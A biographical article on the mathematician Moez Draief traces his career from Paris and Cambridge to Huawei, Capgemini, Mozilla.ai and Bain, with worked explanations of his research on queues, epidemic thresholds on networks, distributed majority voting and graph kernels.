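# Moez Draief: from network probability to Mozilla.ai

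## Career outline, education and academic posts

Moez Draief is an applied mathematician who trained in Paris. He took an engineering degree at École Polytechnique, a master's-level degree in probability and statistics at Pierre and Marie Curie University, and a 2005 doctorate at what is now Université Paris Cité. He spent about twelve years as a researcher in England, at Cambridge and Imperial College London, before moving into industry around 2016. He led AI research at the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, then joined the consultancy Capgemini. In 2023 he became the first managing director of Mozilla.ai, an AI company that the Mozilla Foundation launched that March. He is now a partner in London at the consultancy Bain & Company, where he advises technology, telecommunications and healthcare companies on AI, according to Bain's *Moez Draief*.

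### Training in Paris

Draief specialised in applied mathematics, economics and computer science at École Polytechnique, a French engineering school with a heavily mathematical syllabus, according to *Moez Draief*, his profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts. The best source on his student years is the curriculum vitae of Jean Mairesse, a researcher at the French national research agency CNRS, who supervised him three times.

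Draief first worked with Mairesse as a final-year intern from May to July 2000 (Mairesse, 2016). His project was on perfect simulation, a family of algorithms that draw an exact sample from the long-run behaviour of a random process, which ordinary simulation only approximates. A second internship, from June to September 2001, formed part of his DEA (a one-year French research degree) at Pierre and Marie Curie and dealt with fixed points in queueing theory. A fixed point is a stream of arrivals whose statistics a queue leaves unchanged, so that customers' departure times follow the same probability law as their arrival times. His doctorate ran from October 2001 to January 2005.

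Mairesse also taught a course on that DEA from 1997 to 2004, with François Baccelli and Laurent Massoulié. Baccelli became Draief's second doctoral adviser, and Massoulié later wrote a book with Draief. Given these connections, Draief probably took the course, but there is no record that he did.

The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of doctorates, gives the title of Draief's thesis as "Asymptotic Behaviour of Large Stochastic Networks" and the university as Paris Diderot (Paris 7), now part of Université Paris Cité. The French title in Mairesse's list of students differs slightly, adding the words for "fixed point". The list names no co-supervisor for Draief, although it does for three other students. Both sources give Mairesse as the supervisor and 2005 as the year.

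### The research on queues

A single-server queue is like a post office with one counter. Customers are served in order of arrival, and the line can grow without limit. Each customer's service starts when they arrive or when the previous customer leaves, whichever is later, and they leave when it ends. The arrival times and service times therefore determine everything else about the queue.

Suppose four customers arrive at minutes 0, 1, 5 and 10, with a fifth due at minute 13.

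| Customer | Arrives | Service time | Service starts | Leaves | Time at the very back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Customer 2 arrives at minute 1, waits two minutes for customer 1 to finish, and leaves at minute 6. The last column, which is less familiar, shows how long each customer has nobody behind them. Customer 2 is last in line from minute 1 until customer 3 arrives at minute 5, and customer 3 is last until leaving at minute 7.

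Queueing theorists mostly study a random version, the M/M/1 queue. Arrivals form a Poisson process of rate λ, which means that an arrival is equally likely at every moment regardless of what happened before, and the gaps between arrivals average 1/λ. Service times are exponential, meaning random and memoryless, with average 1/μ. If λ is smaller than μ, the clerk keeps up and the queue settles into a steady state.

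In 1956 Paul Burke proved that customers leave an M/M/1 queue in a Poisson process with the same rate λ as their arrivals. The departure times alone therefore don't reveal the clerk's speed, which is surprising because customers leave at the faster rate μ while the clerk is busy and not at all while the clerk is idle. Edgar Reich found a neat explanation a year later. A film of the queue's length is statistically the same when played backwards, and departures in the original are arrivals in the reversed film, so both must follow the same law. The theorem matters in practice because the output of one queue can feed a second, which is then also an M/M/1 queue, and this makes a whole network tractable.

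In *Queues, Stores, and Tableaux*, Draief, Mairesse and O'Connell (2007) extend the theorem to the last column of the table. (The *Journal of Applied Probability* printed the paper in 2005; 2007 is the date of the online version.) They prove that the departure times and the times at the very back have the same joint distribution as the arrival times and the service times. So the times at the back are memoryless with average 1/μ, and independent of one another and of the departures. The usual textbook version covers only the departure times. The theorem concerns long-run probabilities, so the times on a single morning need not match. In the table, the service times are 3, 3, 1 and 2, while the times at the back are 1, 4, 2 and 2. The totals agree, at nine minutes, because this queue starts and ends empty.

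The times at the back of the queue can also be read as a store's sales. The service times become deliveries to the store, and the gaps between arrivals (1, 4, 5 and 3 minutes) become the number of units buyers want each day. The store keeps unsold stock, and demand that it can't meet is lost. On the first day it receives 3 units, sells 1 and keeps 2. On the second it receives 3 more, sells 4 and keeps 1. On the third it receives 1 and sells both units in stock, although buyers wanted 5. On the last day it receives 2 and sells 2. These sales of 1, 4, 2 and 2 are the last column of the table. The same equations describe both systems, but the natural output is departure times for the queue and sales for the store.

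Draief and colleagues acknowledge that Neil O'Connell and Marc Yor had already proved a joint theorem for a close variant of the queue, and that others had extended it to discrete time. But their method for discrete time is their own. Reich's film trick fails when time moves in whole steps. If the queue has the same length at two successive steps, either nothing happened or one customer came while another left, and the length doesn't show which. Draief and colleagues instead use a zigzag path that rises for the length of each service and falls for the length of each gap between arrivals. Within a busy spell, all zigzags with the same number of customers and the same total rise are equally likely, so reversing the path doesn't change its probability.

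The "tableaux" of the title come from the Robinson–Schensted–Knuth algorithm, a procedure from algebra that sorts a string of numbers into rows. A new number goes at the end of the top row unless that row contains a larger number. If it does, the new number replaces the first larger one, which then goes through the same procedure one row down. In the queue above, each customer contributes as many 1s as there were minutes in the gap before their arrival, then as many 2s as there were minutes in their service. Customer 1 contributes three 2s, customer 2 contributes a 1 and three 2s, and so on. The algorithm sorts the resulting nineteen digits into a top row of 12 and a bottom row of 7. The top row's length is the minute at which customer 4 leaves, and the bottom row's length is the amount the store sells over its first three days, 1 + 4 + 2.

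It was already folklore that the longest row gives the departure time. The paper proves that the shortest row gives the store's total sales, for any number of queues or stores in a chain. It follows that when the random quantities have geometric distributions, rearranging the stores in the chain does not change the distribution of the final output, as Richard Weber had shown for queues in 1979.

In a second paper from the period, *Services within a Busy Period of an M/M/1 Queue and Dyck Paths*, Draief and Mairesse (2007) work out how service times depend on a customer's place in a busy period, the stretch between two moments at which the clerk is idle. With one arrival a minute on average and services averaging half a minute, the first service still averages half a minute, but the last averages only a third of a minute, because a customer can only be last if the service ends before anyone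 else arrives. Draief and Mairesse also show that the times at which services begin do not form a Poisson process, although the times at which they end do.

All this was very probably his doctoral work, but neither the Mathematics Genealogy Project nor Mairesse describes the thesis in enough detail to confirm it. The dates fit. A short version of the first paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2003, and Mairesse lists a talk on the second in Beijing that October, both in the middle of the doctorate. Both papers also list Draief at Mairesse's laboratory at Paris 7, and the thesis title fits them both.

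### Cambridge, Imperial and the visiting posts

The Org lists Draief as a lecturer and Marie Curie Research Fellow at Cambridge from 2004 to 2007. The fellowship is a European Union grant that pays researchers to work abroad. If the dates are right, he started at Cambridge a few months before his doctorate formally ended, which is common. He was then at Imperial from 2007 to 2016. The same profile also lists him as a research scientist at Microsoft in 2011 and a visiting professor at the University of Pennsylvania from 2012 to 2016. No other account of his career confirms either post, and the profile's author is unknown.

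Sources differ on his position at Imperial. The London School of Economics (LSE), which later gave him a visiting post, describes him as a former associate professor. Mozilla (2023), in its post announcing Mozilla.ai, does not give his rank.

| Source | His position at Imperial |
|---|---|
| LSE | Associate Professor |
| Mairesse | Associate Professor |
| The Org | Professor of Intelligent Systems |
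| Bain | professor of intelligent systems and networks |
| Mozilla | an academic |

Draief's rank at Imperial is better supported as associate professor than as professor. His thesis supervisor and a university that appointed him give the first title, while two career profiles give the second. Imperial's system of ranks probably explains some of the disagreement. A biographical note in *Rate-Splitting Multiple Access to Mitigate the Curse of Mobility in (Massive) MIMO Networks* (2021) lists the engineer Bruno Clerckx's ranks there between 2011 and 2020 as lecturer, senior lecturer, reader and full professor, with no mention of associate professor. Another, in *Distributionally Robust Receive Combining* (2024), gives Wei Dai's rank at Imperial as "Senior Lecturer (Associate Professor)", evidently a translation for foreign readers. Draief may also have been a senior lecturer or reader whose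 rank was translated as "associate professor" and later shortened to "professor". This is a guess, and both notes concern Imperial's electrical engineering department, which may not have been his.

None of the five accounts gives his department. The copyright page of *Epidemics and Rumours in Complex Networks*, his book with Massoulié, lists his affiliation only as "Imperial College, London". The Mathematics Genealogy Project credits him with supervising one Imperial doctorate, Maxime Ferreira Da Costa's, which dates from 2018, two years after Draief left.

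Draief continued teaching after he left for industry. By 2020, according to LSE, he had spent two years giving master's courses in Paris, on online statistical learning at the statistics school ENSAE and on Bayesian optimisation at Université Paris Sciences et Lettres. LSE then made him a Visiting Professor in Practice in its Department of Statistics for three years from 7 September 2020. Mozilla's launch post for Mozilla.ai therefore described him as "an academic at Imperial College and LSE". This was technically accurate, since the LSE appointment still had some months to run, but it would mislead a reader who had no other source, because it gives equal weight to nine years at Imperial and a visiting title he took up while working full time at Capgemini.

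### Graphs, degrees and adjacency matrices

The queue papers deal with servers in a line, each feeding the next. Draief is better known for his research on networks of any shape, which takes a few definitions to explain.

A graph, or network, is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. For example, the nodes could be four people, numbered 1 to 4, with an edge between any two who meet regularly. If 1, 2 and 3 all meet one another, and 4 meets only 3, the graph has four edges: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. A node's degree is its number of edges, so persons 1 and 2 have degree 2, person 3 has degree 3 and person 4 has degree 1. The degrees add up to 8, twice the number of edges, because every edge has two ends.

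In a random graph, edges are placed at random according to a stated rule. Thevenin (2016), in *Graphes d'Erdös-Rényi et grandes déviations*, describes the simplest such rule, named after the Hungarian mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi. Every pair of nodes gets an edge with the same probability p, independently of all other pairs. Four people make six pairs. If p is one half, a coin toss decides each pair, the graph has three edges on average, and the graph above has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing. The model is most interesting for very large graphs, where individual tosses stop mattering and regularities appear.

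The adjacency matrix stores a graph as a table, with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. For the four people it looks like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding up a row gives that person's degree. It is more useful to multiply the table by itself as a matrix, which gives the number of two-step routes between each pair of people. Persons 1 and 4 never meet, but both meet person 3, so their entry in the result is 1. Multiplying the result by the original table gives the number of three-step routes, and so on. An infection that starts with person 1 can reach person 4 only along one of these routes.

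## Research on how epidemics spread through networks

In *Thresholds for Virus Spread on Networks* (2008), Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié count routes of this kind to work out when an infection, such as a computer virus or worm, must stay small. A virus usually needs someone to open an attachment or run a program before it can copy itself, while a worm spreads without help, for example by trying internet addresses at random. An email virus that mails itself to everyone in its victim's address book spreads along a graph whose edges join people who write to each other. They wanted to know which features of such a graph determine how far the infection spreads.

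Draief began the paper at Cambridge with Ayalvadi Ganesh and Laurent Massoulié, both then at Microsoft Research. They released a preprint in 2006, and the *Annals of Applied Probability* published the final version in April 2008, after Draief had moved to Imperial.

Epidemiologists usually predict the size of an outbreak from the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people that one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. If R₀ is above 1, the infection can reach a sizeable share of the population, and if it is below 1, the share is close to zero. This works well when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a network, each node has its own neighbours and so its own reproduction number, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. In *Analysis and Control of Epidemics*, Nowzari, Preciado and Pappas (2015) blame crude models that ignore the network for estimates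 of the reproduction number of SARS in 2002–2003 that were far too high.

### The Reed–Frost model

In an SIR model, each node is susceptible, infected or removed, and a removed node can't catch the infection again. For a computer, removal could mean that someone has patched it or cut it off from the network. The Reed–Frost model is a simple SIR model in which time moves in steps. At each step, every infected node makes one attempt to infect each susceptible neighbour and is then removed. Each attempt succeeds with probability β, independently of the others. The outbreak ends when no infected nodes are left.

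Each edge gets at most one infection attempt that matters, so whether it would transmit the infection can be decided at random in advance. Each edge is independently kept with probability β and deleted otherwise. The nodes that ever become infected are then exactly those still connected to an initially infected node.

Among the four people from the previous section, 1, 2 and 3 all meet and 4 meets only 3. If β is 0.2 and person 1 is infected, person 3 catches the infection directly with probability 0.2, and the route through person 2 raises this to 0.232. Person 2 has the same chance by symmetry. Person 4 can catch it only from person 3, with probability 0.232 × 0.2, or about 0.046. On average, 1.51 people are ever infected, including person 1.

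This calculation is easy for four people but quickly becomes impractical for large networks, which is why mathematicians look for bounds.

### The spectral radius and the theorem

The spectral radius, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix in absolute value. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches some vector without changing the line along which it points. λ is also the factor by which the number of routes grows, in the long run, with each added step. The four-person graph has 8 one-step routes (each edge counts once in each direction), 18 two-step routes, then 38, 84 and 180. The ratio of each number to the one before settles at about 2.17, which is λ.

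The spectral radius, λ, lies between the average degree and the highest degree, which are 2 and 3 here. If every node has the same degree, λ equals that degree.

Each extra step multiplies the number of routes by about λ, but it also multiplies the chance that any one route carries the infection all the way by β. If βλ is below 1, long routes therefore contribute less and less. The main theorem makes this precise. Suppose that a connected network has n nodes, of which m are infected at the start. If βλ < 1, then

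expected number ever infected ≤ √(n × m) / (1 − βλ).

For example, if one computer in a network of a million is infected and βλ is 0.5, the average outbreak reaches at most 2,000 computers, or 0.2% of the network. Draief and colleagues state the theorem this way in the preprint. In the journal version, they instead state a bound on the probability of a large outbreak, derived from the same bound on the average.

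The proof has three steps. First, an infection that reaches a node after t steps must have followed a route of t edges from one of the initial cases. Each route carries the infection all the way with probability at most βᵗ. The probability that at least one route succeeds is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so it is at most βᵗ times the number of routes. Powers of the adjacency matrix A count the routes, so (βA)ᵗ contains these upper limits. The count includes routes that double back, which a real infection can't follow, but this only makes the limits looser.

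The second step adds up the limits for all times, which gives the series I + βA + (βA)² + …, where the identity matrix I accounts for the initial cases. This is the matrix version of 1 + x + x² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − x) when x is between 0 and 1. When βλ is below 1, the matrix series adds up to the inverse matrix (I − βA)⁻¹.

The third step reduces this matrix to a single number. The starting position can be written as a vector with a 1 for each infected node and a 0 for every other node. By Pythagoras's theorem, its length is √m. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix (I − βA)⁻¹ is 1/(1 − βλ), so the matrix can lengthen a vector by at most that factor. The sum of n numbers is at most √n times the length of the vector they form. Multiplying the three factors gives the theorem.

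In the four-person example, the true average is 1.51, the sum over routes is 1.74, and the final bound is about 3.5. Most of the slack therefore comes from the third step. A bound of 3.5 isn't very useful for four people, but √n grows much more slowly than n, so the theorem becomes useful for large networks.

Draief and colleagues also prove tighter bounds for some graphs. If every node has the same degree, the √n disappears and the average is at most m/(1 − βλ). For any graph with highest degree Δ, the average is at most m/(1 − βΔ) if βΔ is below 1, a stricter condition. The main bound also holds when nodes stay infectious for random lengths of time, if β is replaced by the overall chance that an infected node infects a given neighbour.

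### Three examples

A star with 101 nodes has a central hub joined to 100 leaves and no other edges. Its spectral radius is √100, or 10. If β is 0.05, then βλ is 0.5 and the theorem gives a bound of about 20. If the outbreak starts at the hub, it infects five leaves on average and stops there because the leaves have no other neighbours, so the expected total is 6. If it starts at a leaf, the hub has a 1 in 20 chance of being infected, and the expected total is about 1.3.

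The theorem gives the same bound in both cases because it depends on the number of initial infections, not their location. The √n can't be dropped in general, because if the star grows while βλ stays at 0.5, the expected outbreak size from the hub grows in proportion to √n.

In a complete graph, every node is joined to every other. With 1,001 nodes, λ is 1,000. If β is 0.0005, then βλ is 0.5, and by the bound for equal degrees, an outbreak that starts at one node has an average size of at most 2 nodes. If β is 0.002, then βλ is 2, and the average size is about 635 nodes.

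The larger figure comes from tossing the coins in advance, which turns the complete graph into an Erdős–Rényi random graph. If nodes keep an average of c edges and c is above 1, one "giant component" contains a fixed share g of all nodes, where g + e^(−cg) = 1. For c = 2, g is about 0.80. The first infected node therefore has about an 80% chance of belonging to the giant component, in which case about 80% of all nodes catch the infection. Otherwise the outbreak is tiny. The average outbreak reaches a share of about g², or 63% of the network.

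The third example is a long ring, in which every node has two neighbours and λ is 2. If β is 0.8, then βλ is 1.6, which is above 1. But the infection can only spread outwards in two directions, and a single failed attempt stops it in that direction. It infects an average of four nodes on each side, for a total of nine including the node where it starts, however long the ring is.

| Network | First case | β | βλ | Upper bound | Expected number infected |
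|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, 101 nodes | hub | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 | 6 |
| Star, 101 nodes | leaf | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Complete graph, 1,001 nodes | any | 0.002 | 2 | none | 635 |
| Long ring | any | 0.8 | 1.6 | none | 9 |

When βλ is below 1, an outbreak must be small as a share of a large network. The converse of the theorem is false, because an outbreak on a ring can stay small even when βλ is above 1.

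### Random and power-law networks

Although the converse fails in general, Draief and colleagues show that many networks of practical interest do have a threshold. One example is the Erdős–Rényi graph with edge probability p. The infection crosses each edge with probability β, so the outbreak behaves like an Erdős–Rényi graph with edge probability βp. The outbreak changes from small to large when β times the average degree passes 1. This agrees with the theorem as long as the average degree grows faster than the logarithm of n, because all the degrees, and therefore λ, are then close to the average degree.

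Real networks often have much more uneven degrees. In a power-law graph, the number of nodes with degree k is proportional to k raised to a negative power, the size of which is called the exponent. Draief and colleagues cite an estimate of about 2.1 for the map of autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the internet. With that exponent, nodes with ten times the degree are about 126 times rarer, which still leaves some extremely well-connected nodes.

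For exponents between 2 and 3, they prove that there is no threshold. However small β is, the expected outbreak from a single node is a fixed share of the network as n grows. This is because the best-connected nodes have enough links among themselves to sustain the infection, and any other node has a fixed chance of passing it to them.

That share can be very small. If the average degree is 4 and β is 0.05, the formula in the proof gives a core of at most 14% of nodes when the exponent is 2.1, and 0.8% when it is 2.5. When the exponent is 2.9, the core is less than one node in ten trillion, so the proof guarantees nothing about a network of realistic size.

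The results for exponents above 3 are less complete. In the main model, Draief and colleagues show only that a large outbreak occurs if β times the average degree is above 1. For a different random graph, they find that the threshold for β is half the amount by which the exponent exceeds 3, so an exponent of 4 gives a threshold of 0.5. The preprint also included a claim that, for exponents above 3, a large outbreak requires a highly connected node among the first cases, but the published version omits it. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a review of models of how opinions and infections spread, also puts the dividing line at 3, with no threshold for exponents up to 3 and a positive one above.

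### Later results on the threshold

The main question left open was what happens above 1/λ in an arbitrary network. *Percolation on Dense Graph Sequences* (Bollobás, Borgs and colleagues, 2010) settled it for dense graphs, in which the average node is joined to a fixed share of all the others. Percolation means keeping each edge with a given probability and studying what remains connected. In dense graphs, a giant component appears exactly when β passes 1/λ, and an outbreak can be large only if the first infected node belongs to that component. Most computer networks are too sparse for this result to apply.

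*The Critical Probability for Percolation on Finite Graphs* (Christoph, Morawski and Wigderson, 2026) extends the result to essentially any finite graph, but with a weaker conclusion. Above 1/λ, there is usually a connected group whose size is at least a fixed multiple of λ. Below it, the largest group usually has at most a fixed multiple of √n nodes. The first bound can't be a fixed share of the whole network, because in a graph made of many separate clusters, no outbreak can grow larger than one cluster. The bound also holds for the ring, where λ is 2 and a group of nine nodes is more than large enough.

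Other researchers have tightened the 2008 bound. Lemonnier, Scaman and Vayatis (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Influence in Diffusion Networks*, replace the adjacency matrix with one that depends on which nodes are infected first. They prove that their bound is always at least as tight, and it also covers the case where βλ is above 1. Abbe, Kulkarni and Lee (2017), in *Nonbacktracking Bounds on the Influence in Independent Cascade Models*, exclude routes that go along an edge and straight back again. These routes are part of the reason that the sum for the four people came to 1.74 instead of 1.51. Applied to the star with 101 nodes, the three upper bounds compare as follows:

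| | From the hub | From a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 6 | 1.3 |
| Draief and colleagues | 20 | 20 |
| Lemonnier and colleagues | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Abbe and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 |

The last method is exact here because a star has no loops. But it requires a calculation that passes messages along every edge of the network, whereas the 2008 bound requires only n, m, β and λ.

The threshold is also hard to use as a defence against real malware. Lee, Tenneti and Eun point out in *Transient Dynamics of Epidemic Spreading and Its Mitigation on Large Networks* (2019) that λ is at least the square root of the highest degree. If one account in a social network has a million contacts, λ is at least 1,000, so the theorem applies only if β is below 1 in 1,000. They add that patches can take weeks, months or years to appear after someone discovers a threat, and infected machines stay infectious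 in the meantime. Draief and colleagues, aware of the timing problem, argued that automatic quarantine could remove infected machines about as fast as a worm spreads, and that email viruses spread slowly enough for antivirus software to keep up.

### The book with Massoulié

Draief and Massoulié taught a graduate course at Cambridge from 2005 to 2007 and turned their lecture notes into a short book, *Epidemics and Rumours in Complex Networks*. Cambridge University Press published it as number 369 in the London Mathematical Society Lecture Note Series. The copyright page gives 2010 as the year of first publication, but the publisher's website dates the printed book to 2009. The book is for applied mathematicians and computer scientists with a solid undergraduate grounding in probability.

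The first of its two parts, "Shapeless Networks", covers populations in which anyone can infect anyone else. It begins with branching processes, which are random family trees. A family is certain to die out if individuals have fewer than one child on average, but it may survive forever if they have more than one. An early outbreak behaves in much the same way, since each case produces new ones. The next chapters use Erdős–Rényi graphs to work out how many people a Reed–Frost epidemic reaches, under what conditions it reaches everyone, and how long that takes. The last chapter of this part shows when ordinary differential equations can replace the random model.

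The second part, "Structured Networks", covers small-world networks, in which short chains link distant nodes, and how power laws arise when new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones. In its third chapter, *Epidemics on General Graphs*, Draief and Massoulié (2009) return to the spectral radius. Besides the SIR model, they analyze how long an infection lasts in the SIS model, where a node that recovers can be infected again. Nowzari and colleagues describe a parallel result that if the ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate is below 1/λ, the infection dies out quickly, in a time that grows at most logarithmically with the number of nodes. The book's final chapter is about how to choose the first people to target in viral marketing so that news of a product spreads as widely as possible.

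The book relies on three main tools. Large deviations inequalities put an upper limit on the chance that a random total is far from its average. Coupling builds two random processes from the same random draws to compare them directly. Poisson approximation replaces the number of rare events, such as nodes having no edges, with a simpler random number that has nearly the same distribution.

There is little record of how Draief and Massoulié's book was received. A reviewer for Zentralblatt MATH, a mathematics reviewing service, called it "a nice introduction" at the level of a graduate course. The Mathematical Association of America listed the book and its chapter titles but said it did not plan to review it.

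Rumours and diseases can share a model because both pass from those who have them to those who don't, and a second exposure adds nothing. The model needs only a graph, a probability of transmission and a rule for when a node stops spreading. According to Draief and Massoulié, computer scientists in the late 1980s first proposed copying epidemics to spread useful information, to keep distributed databases consistent. Later uses included live video over peer-to-peer networks and security updates for mobile phones. The method needs no central control, and choosing contacts at random can work as well as choosing them carefully. An engineer sending out an update wants it to reach every node, which is the reverse of the aim in disease control.

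Nowzari and colleagues note that the Reed–Frost model, in which an infected individual has one chance to infect each neighbour, suits an email virus better than flu, which people can catch at any time while they are in contact with someone infectious. Rumours also differ from diseases because people often stop repeating a story when they find that everyone has heard it, whereas patients recover whether or not their neighbours are already ill. Daryl Daley and David Kendall built this into a model of rumours in the 1960s. In a large, well-mixed population, their model has no threshold, and the rumour reaches about 80% of people however readily they pass it on.

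## From university research to Huawei and Capgemini

In an interview for DataIQ, a website that ranks people in data and AI, Draief says he collaborated with Microsoft, IBM and the media technology company Technicolor while he was at Imperial (*Dr Moez Draief, Vice President Analytics, Capgemini Invent*). He doesn't describe the projects, but his publications show the link with Microsoft. Ganesh and Massoulié, his co-authors on the epidemic paper, were at Microsoft Research, and so was Milan Vojnović when he and Draief wrote a paper about how a network can settle a vote.

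### How a network can take a vote

In *Convergence Speed of Binary Interval Consensus*, Draief and Vojnović (2012) work out how long it takes the nodes of a graph to agree on the answer that most of them began with, when each node has very little memory and can only exchange short messages with its neighbours. The nodes could be 1,000 sensors that have each made one observation and must agree on whether a fire has started, with no central computer to count the votes.

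In the simplest method, each node copies the opinion of whichever neighbour it contacts. All the nodes eventually agree, but often on the wrong answer. In a complete graph, the chance of error equals the minority's share of the votes, so a 600–400 vote produces the wrong result 40% of the time. In 2009 Bénézit, Thiran and Vetterli proposed a method that always finds the true majority on any connected graph, but they did not establish how fast it works.

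In their method, each node holds a firm yes, a firm no, a weak yes or a weak no. When two nodes meet, they follow these rules:

- A firm yes and a firm no cancel out. Both become weak, and each node switches to the other's side.
- A firm vote that meets a weak one moves to the other node, and leaves behind a weak vote for its own side.
- A weak yes and a weak no swap places.

Any other meeting changes nothing. Here is a short run with four sensors in a line, of which only the first starts with a yes:

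| Contact | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | firm yes | firm no | firm no | firm no |
| 1 and 2 | weak no | weak yes | firm no | firm no |
| 1 and 2 | weak yes | weak no | firm no | firm no |
| 2 and 3 | weak yes | firm no | weak no | firm no |
| 1 and 2 | firm no | weak no | weak no | firm no |

The method works because firm votes disappear only in opposing pairs, so the majority's lead among firm votes never changes. Here no leads by two, so two firm noes survive. They keep moving from node to node, but every sensor's answer stays no. In a tie, no firm votes survive, and the weak ones swap places forever.

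Draief and Vojnović let each pair of neighbours meet at random moments, like the arrivals at the queues in Draief's doctoral research. They prove that the average time until everyone has the right answer is at most

2(log n + 1) / δ,

where n is the number of nodes, log is the natural logarithm and δ depends on the graph and on the size of the majority. A minority vote wanders around the graph until it runs into a firm majority vote. Roughly speaking, δ is the rate at which this happens when the surviving majority votes are in the least helpful places. As in the epidemic theorem, the key number is an eigenvalue, this time of a matrix of contact rates.

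The process has two stages, since the firm minority votes disappear first and the weak ones afterwards. For a complete graph, Draief and Vojnović also give an exact formula for the average length of the first stage. If there are 1,000 nodes and each makes one contact a second on average, the formula gives these times:

| Vote | Average time until no firm minority votes remain |
|---|---|
| 750–250 | 11 seconds |
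| 600–400 | 27 seconds |
| 510–490 | 178 seconds |
| 501–499 | 747 seconds |

A close vote is therefore slow, because few firm majority votes are left to meet the last firm minority votes. The size of the network matters much less. With a million nodes and the same 60% majority, the first stage takes 62 seconds, a little over twice as long as with 1,000 nodes.

The shape of the graph can matter far more than either. The next table shows the general bound for the first stage of a 600–400 vote, using the paper's contact rates.

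| Network of 1,000 nodes | Contacts per second in the whole network | Upper bound on the average time | Contacts in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 500 | 40 seconds | 20,000 |
| Star | 1 | 11 hours | 40,000 |
| Ring | 1,000 | 6 days | 514 million |

The star looks slow mainly because its hub handles only one contact a second, so each leaf waits about 17 minutes between contacts. The star needs only about twice as many contacts as the complete graph. The ring is more fundamentally slow because votes move back and forth at random, and a random walk typically needs about 10,000 moves to get 100 places from where it began. In Draief and Vojnović's simulations of a ring, the time for the first stage grows with the size of the network as the bound predicts, but the bound overestimates the time for the second stage.

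The *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization* published the paper in 2012, and researchers still cite it, for example in *Ranking Opinions with Few States in Population Protocols* (2026). In *Space-efficient population protocols for exact majority on general graphs*, Rybicki, Solnerzik and colleagues (2025) call the analysis "clever" but note that it gives explicit formulas for δ only on particular types of graph. They replace δ with a quantity that is easier to interpret: the majority's lead, as a share of all nodes, divided by the time a random walk on the graph takes to forget its starting point.

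Other researchers have found faster methods that use more memory. In *A time and space optimal stable population protocol solving exact majority* (2021), Doty, Eftekhari and colleagues let the number of states per node grow in proportion to log n. On a complete graph, the time then also grows only in proportion to log n, even if a single vote decides the result.

### Noah's Ark Lab

Draief's first industry job after Imperial was at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. Huawei (2016) describes the lab as its research unit for AI, machine learning and data mining, and says it uses the lab's technology in smartphones, telecom networks and cloud services. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Qiang Yang, a professor there, set up the lab in 2012.

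The lab is part of Huawei's 2012 Research Institute, named after the disaster film *2012*, in which people build arks. By early 2019 Noah's Ark had more than 300 scientists in 12 cities, Zhu reported in *Huawei flexes its muscles* after a press tour. Its staff showed journalists a self-driving car and a system that adjusts wireless networks to use less power. The system had saved one province 8 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Draief told DataIQ that he had worked on energy use in telecommunication systems, but didn't say for which employer.

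LSE lists Draief as Chief Scientist for Artificial Intelligence, and Bain adds that he led the lab's AI Foundation group. The Org says he worked there on machine learning for networked systems and credits him with numerous papers and several patents.

The lab has since moved into large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to process and produce language. Wang Yunhe, the lab's director and a key architect of Huawei's PanguLM, left the company in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy*.

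### Comparing graphs with KONG

One of Draief's papers from Huawei, *KONG* (Draief, Kutzkov and colleagues, 2018), is about how a computer can sort whole graphs into classes. *KONG*, short for "kernels for ordered-neighborhood graphs", lists him at the lab's Paris branch. His co-authors included Vojnović, who had moved to LSE, and Kevin Scaman, a Huawei colleague who had earlier helped to tighten the 2008 epidemic bound.

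A kernel is a function that scores how similar two objects are. Some machine-learning methods, such as support vector machines, can learn to classify objects from these scores alone. With a graph kernel, for example, a program can learn from molecules that do and don't cause mutations, then predict whether a new one will. Most graph kernels break both graphs into small parts, compare each part of one with each part of the other, and add up the scores.

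In many graphs, a node's neighbours have a natural order. For example, if edges join shoppers to the products they buy, the purchase dates put each shopper's products in order. Draief and colleagues believed their graph kernels were the first designed to use this order.

Their method writes the labels around each node, in order, as a string of letters and counts the runs of k consecutive letters, known as k-grams. Suppose one shopper buys milk, bread and then wine, and another buys the same products in reverse, giving the strings MBW and WBM. With k = 1, the shoppers look identical because their strings contain the same letters. With k = 2, their similarity is zero because the first string's pairs, MB and BW, don't match the second's, WB and BM.

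The counts for each node form a vector, and the sum of these vectors represents the whole graph. To compare two graphs, the program multiplies the matching entries of their vectors and adds up the results. A simple classifier can also use the vectors directly, which avoids scoring every pair of graphs. For 3,400 graphs, a full table of scores would have more than 11 million entries.

The vectors can be very long, since 1,000 different labels give a million possible pairs. Draief and colleagues shorten them with Count-Sketch, an existing technique that randomly assigns each k-gram to one of a limited number of bins, then randomly adds its count to the bin or subtracts it. The contributions of k-grams that share a bin cancel out on average, so the short vectors give nearly the same similarity scores as the long ones.

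With sketching, the program also doesn't need to store long strings. To describe everything within two steps of a node, it joins the strings of the node's neighbours. The sketch of the joined string is the sum of the neighbours' sketches, plus the few k-grams that cross a join. When the k-grams are pairs of letters, the program therefore needs to store only the first and last letter of each string along with its sketch. If k and the number of steps stay small, the running time grows in proportion to the number of edges.

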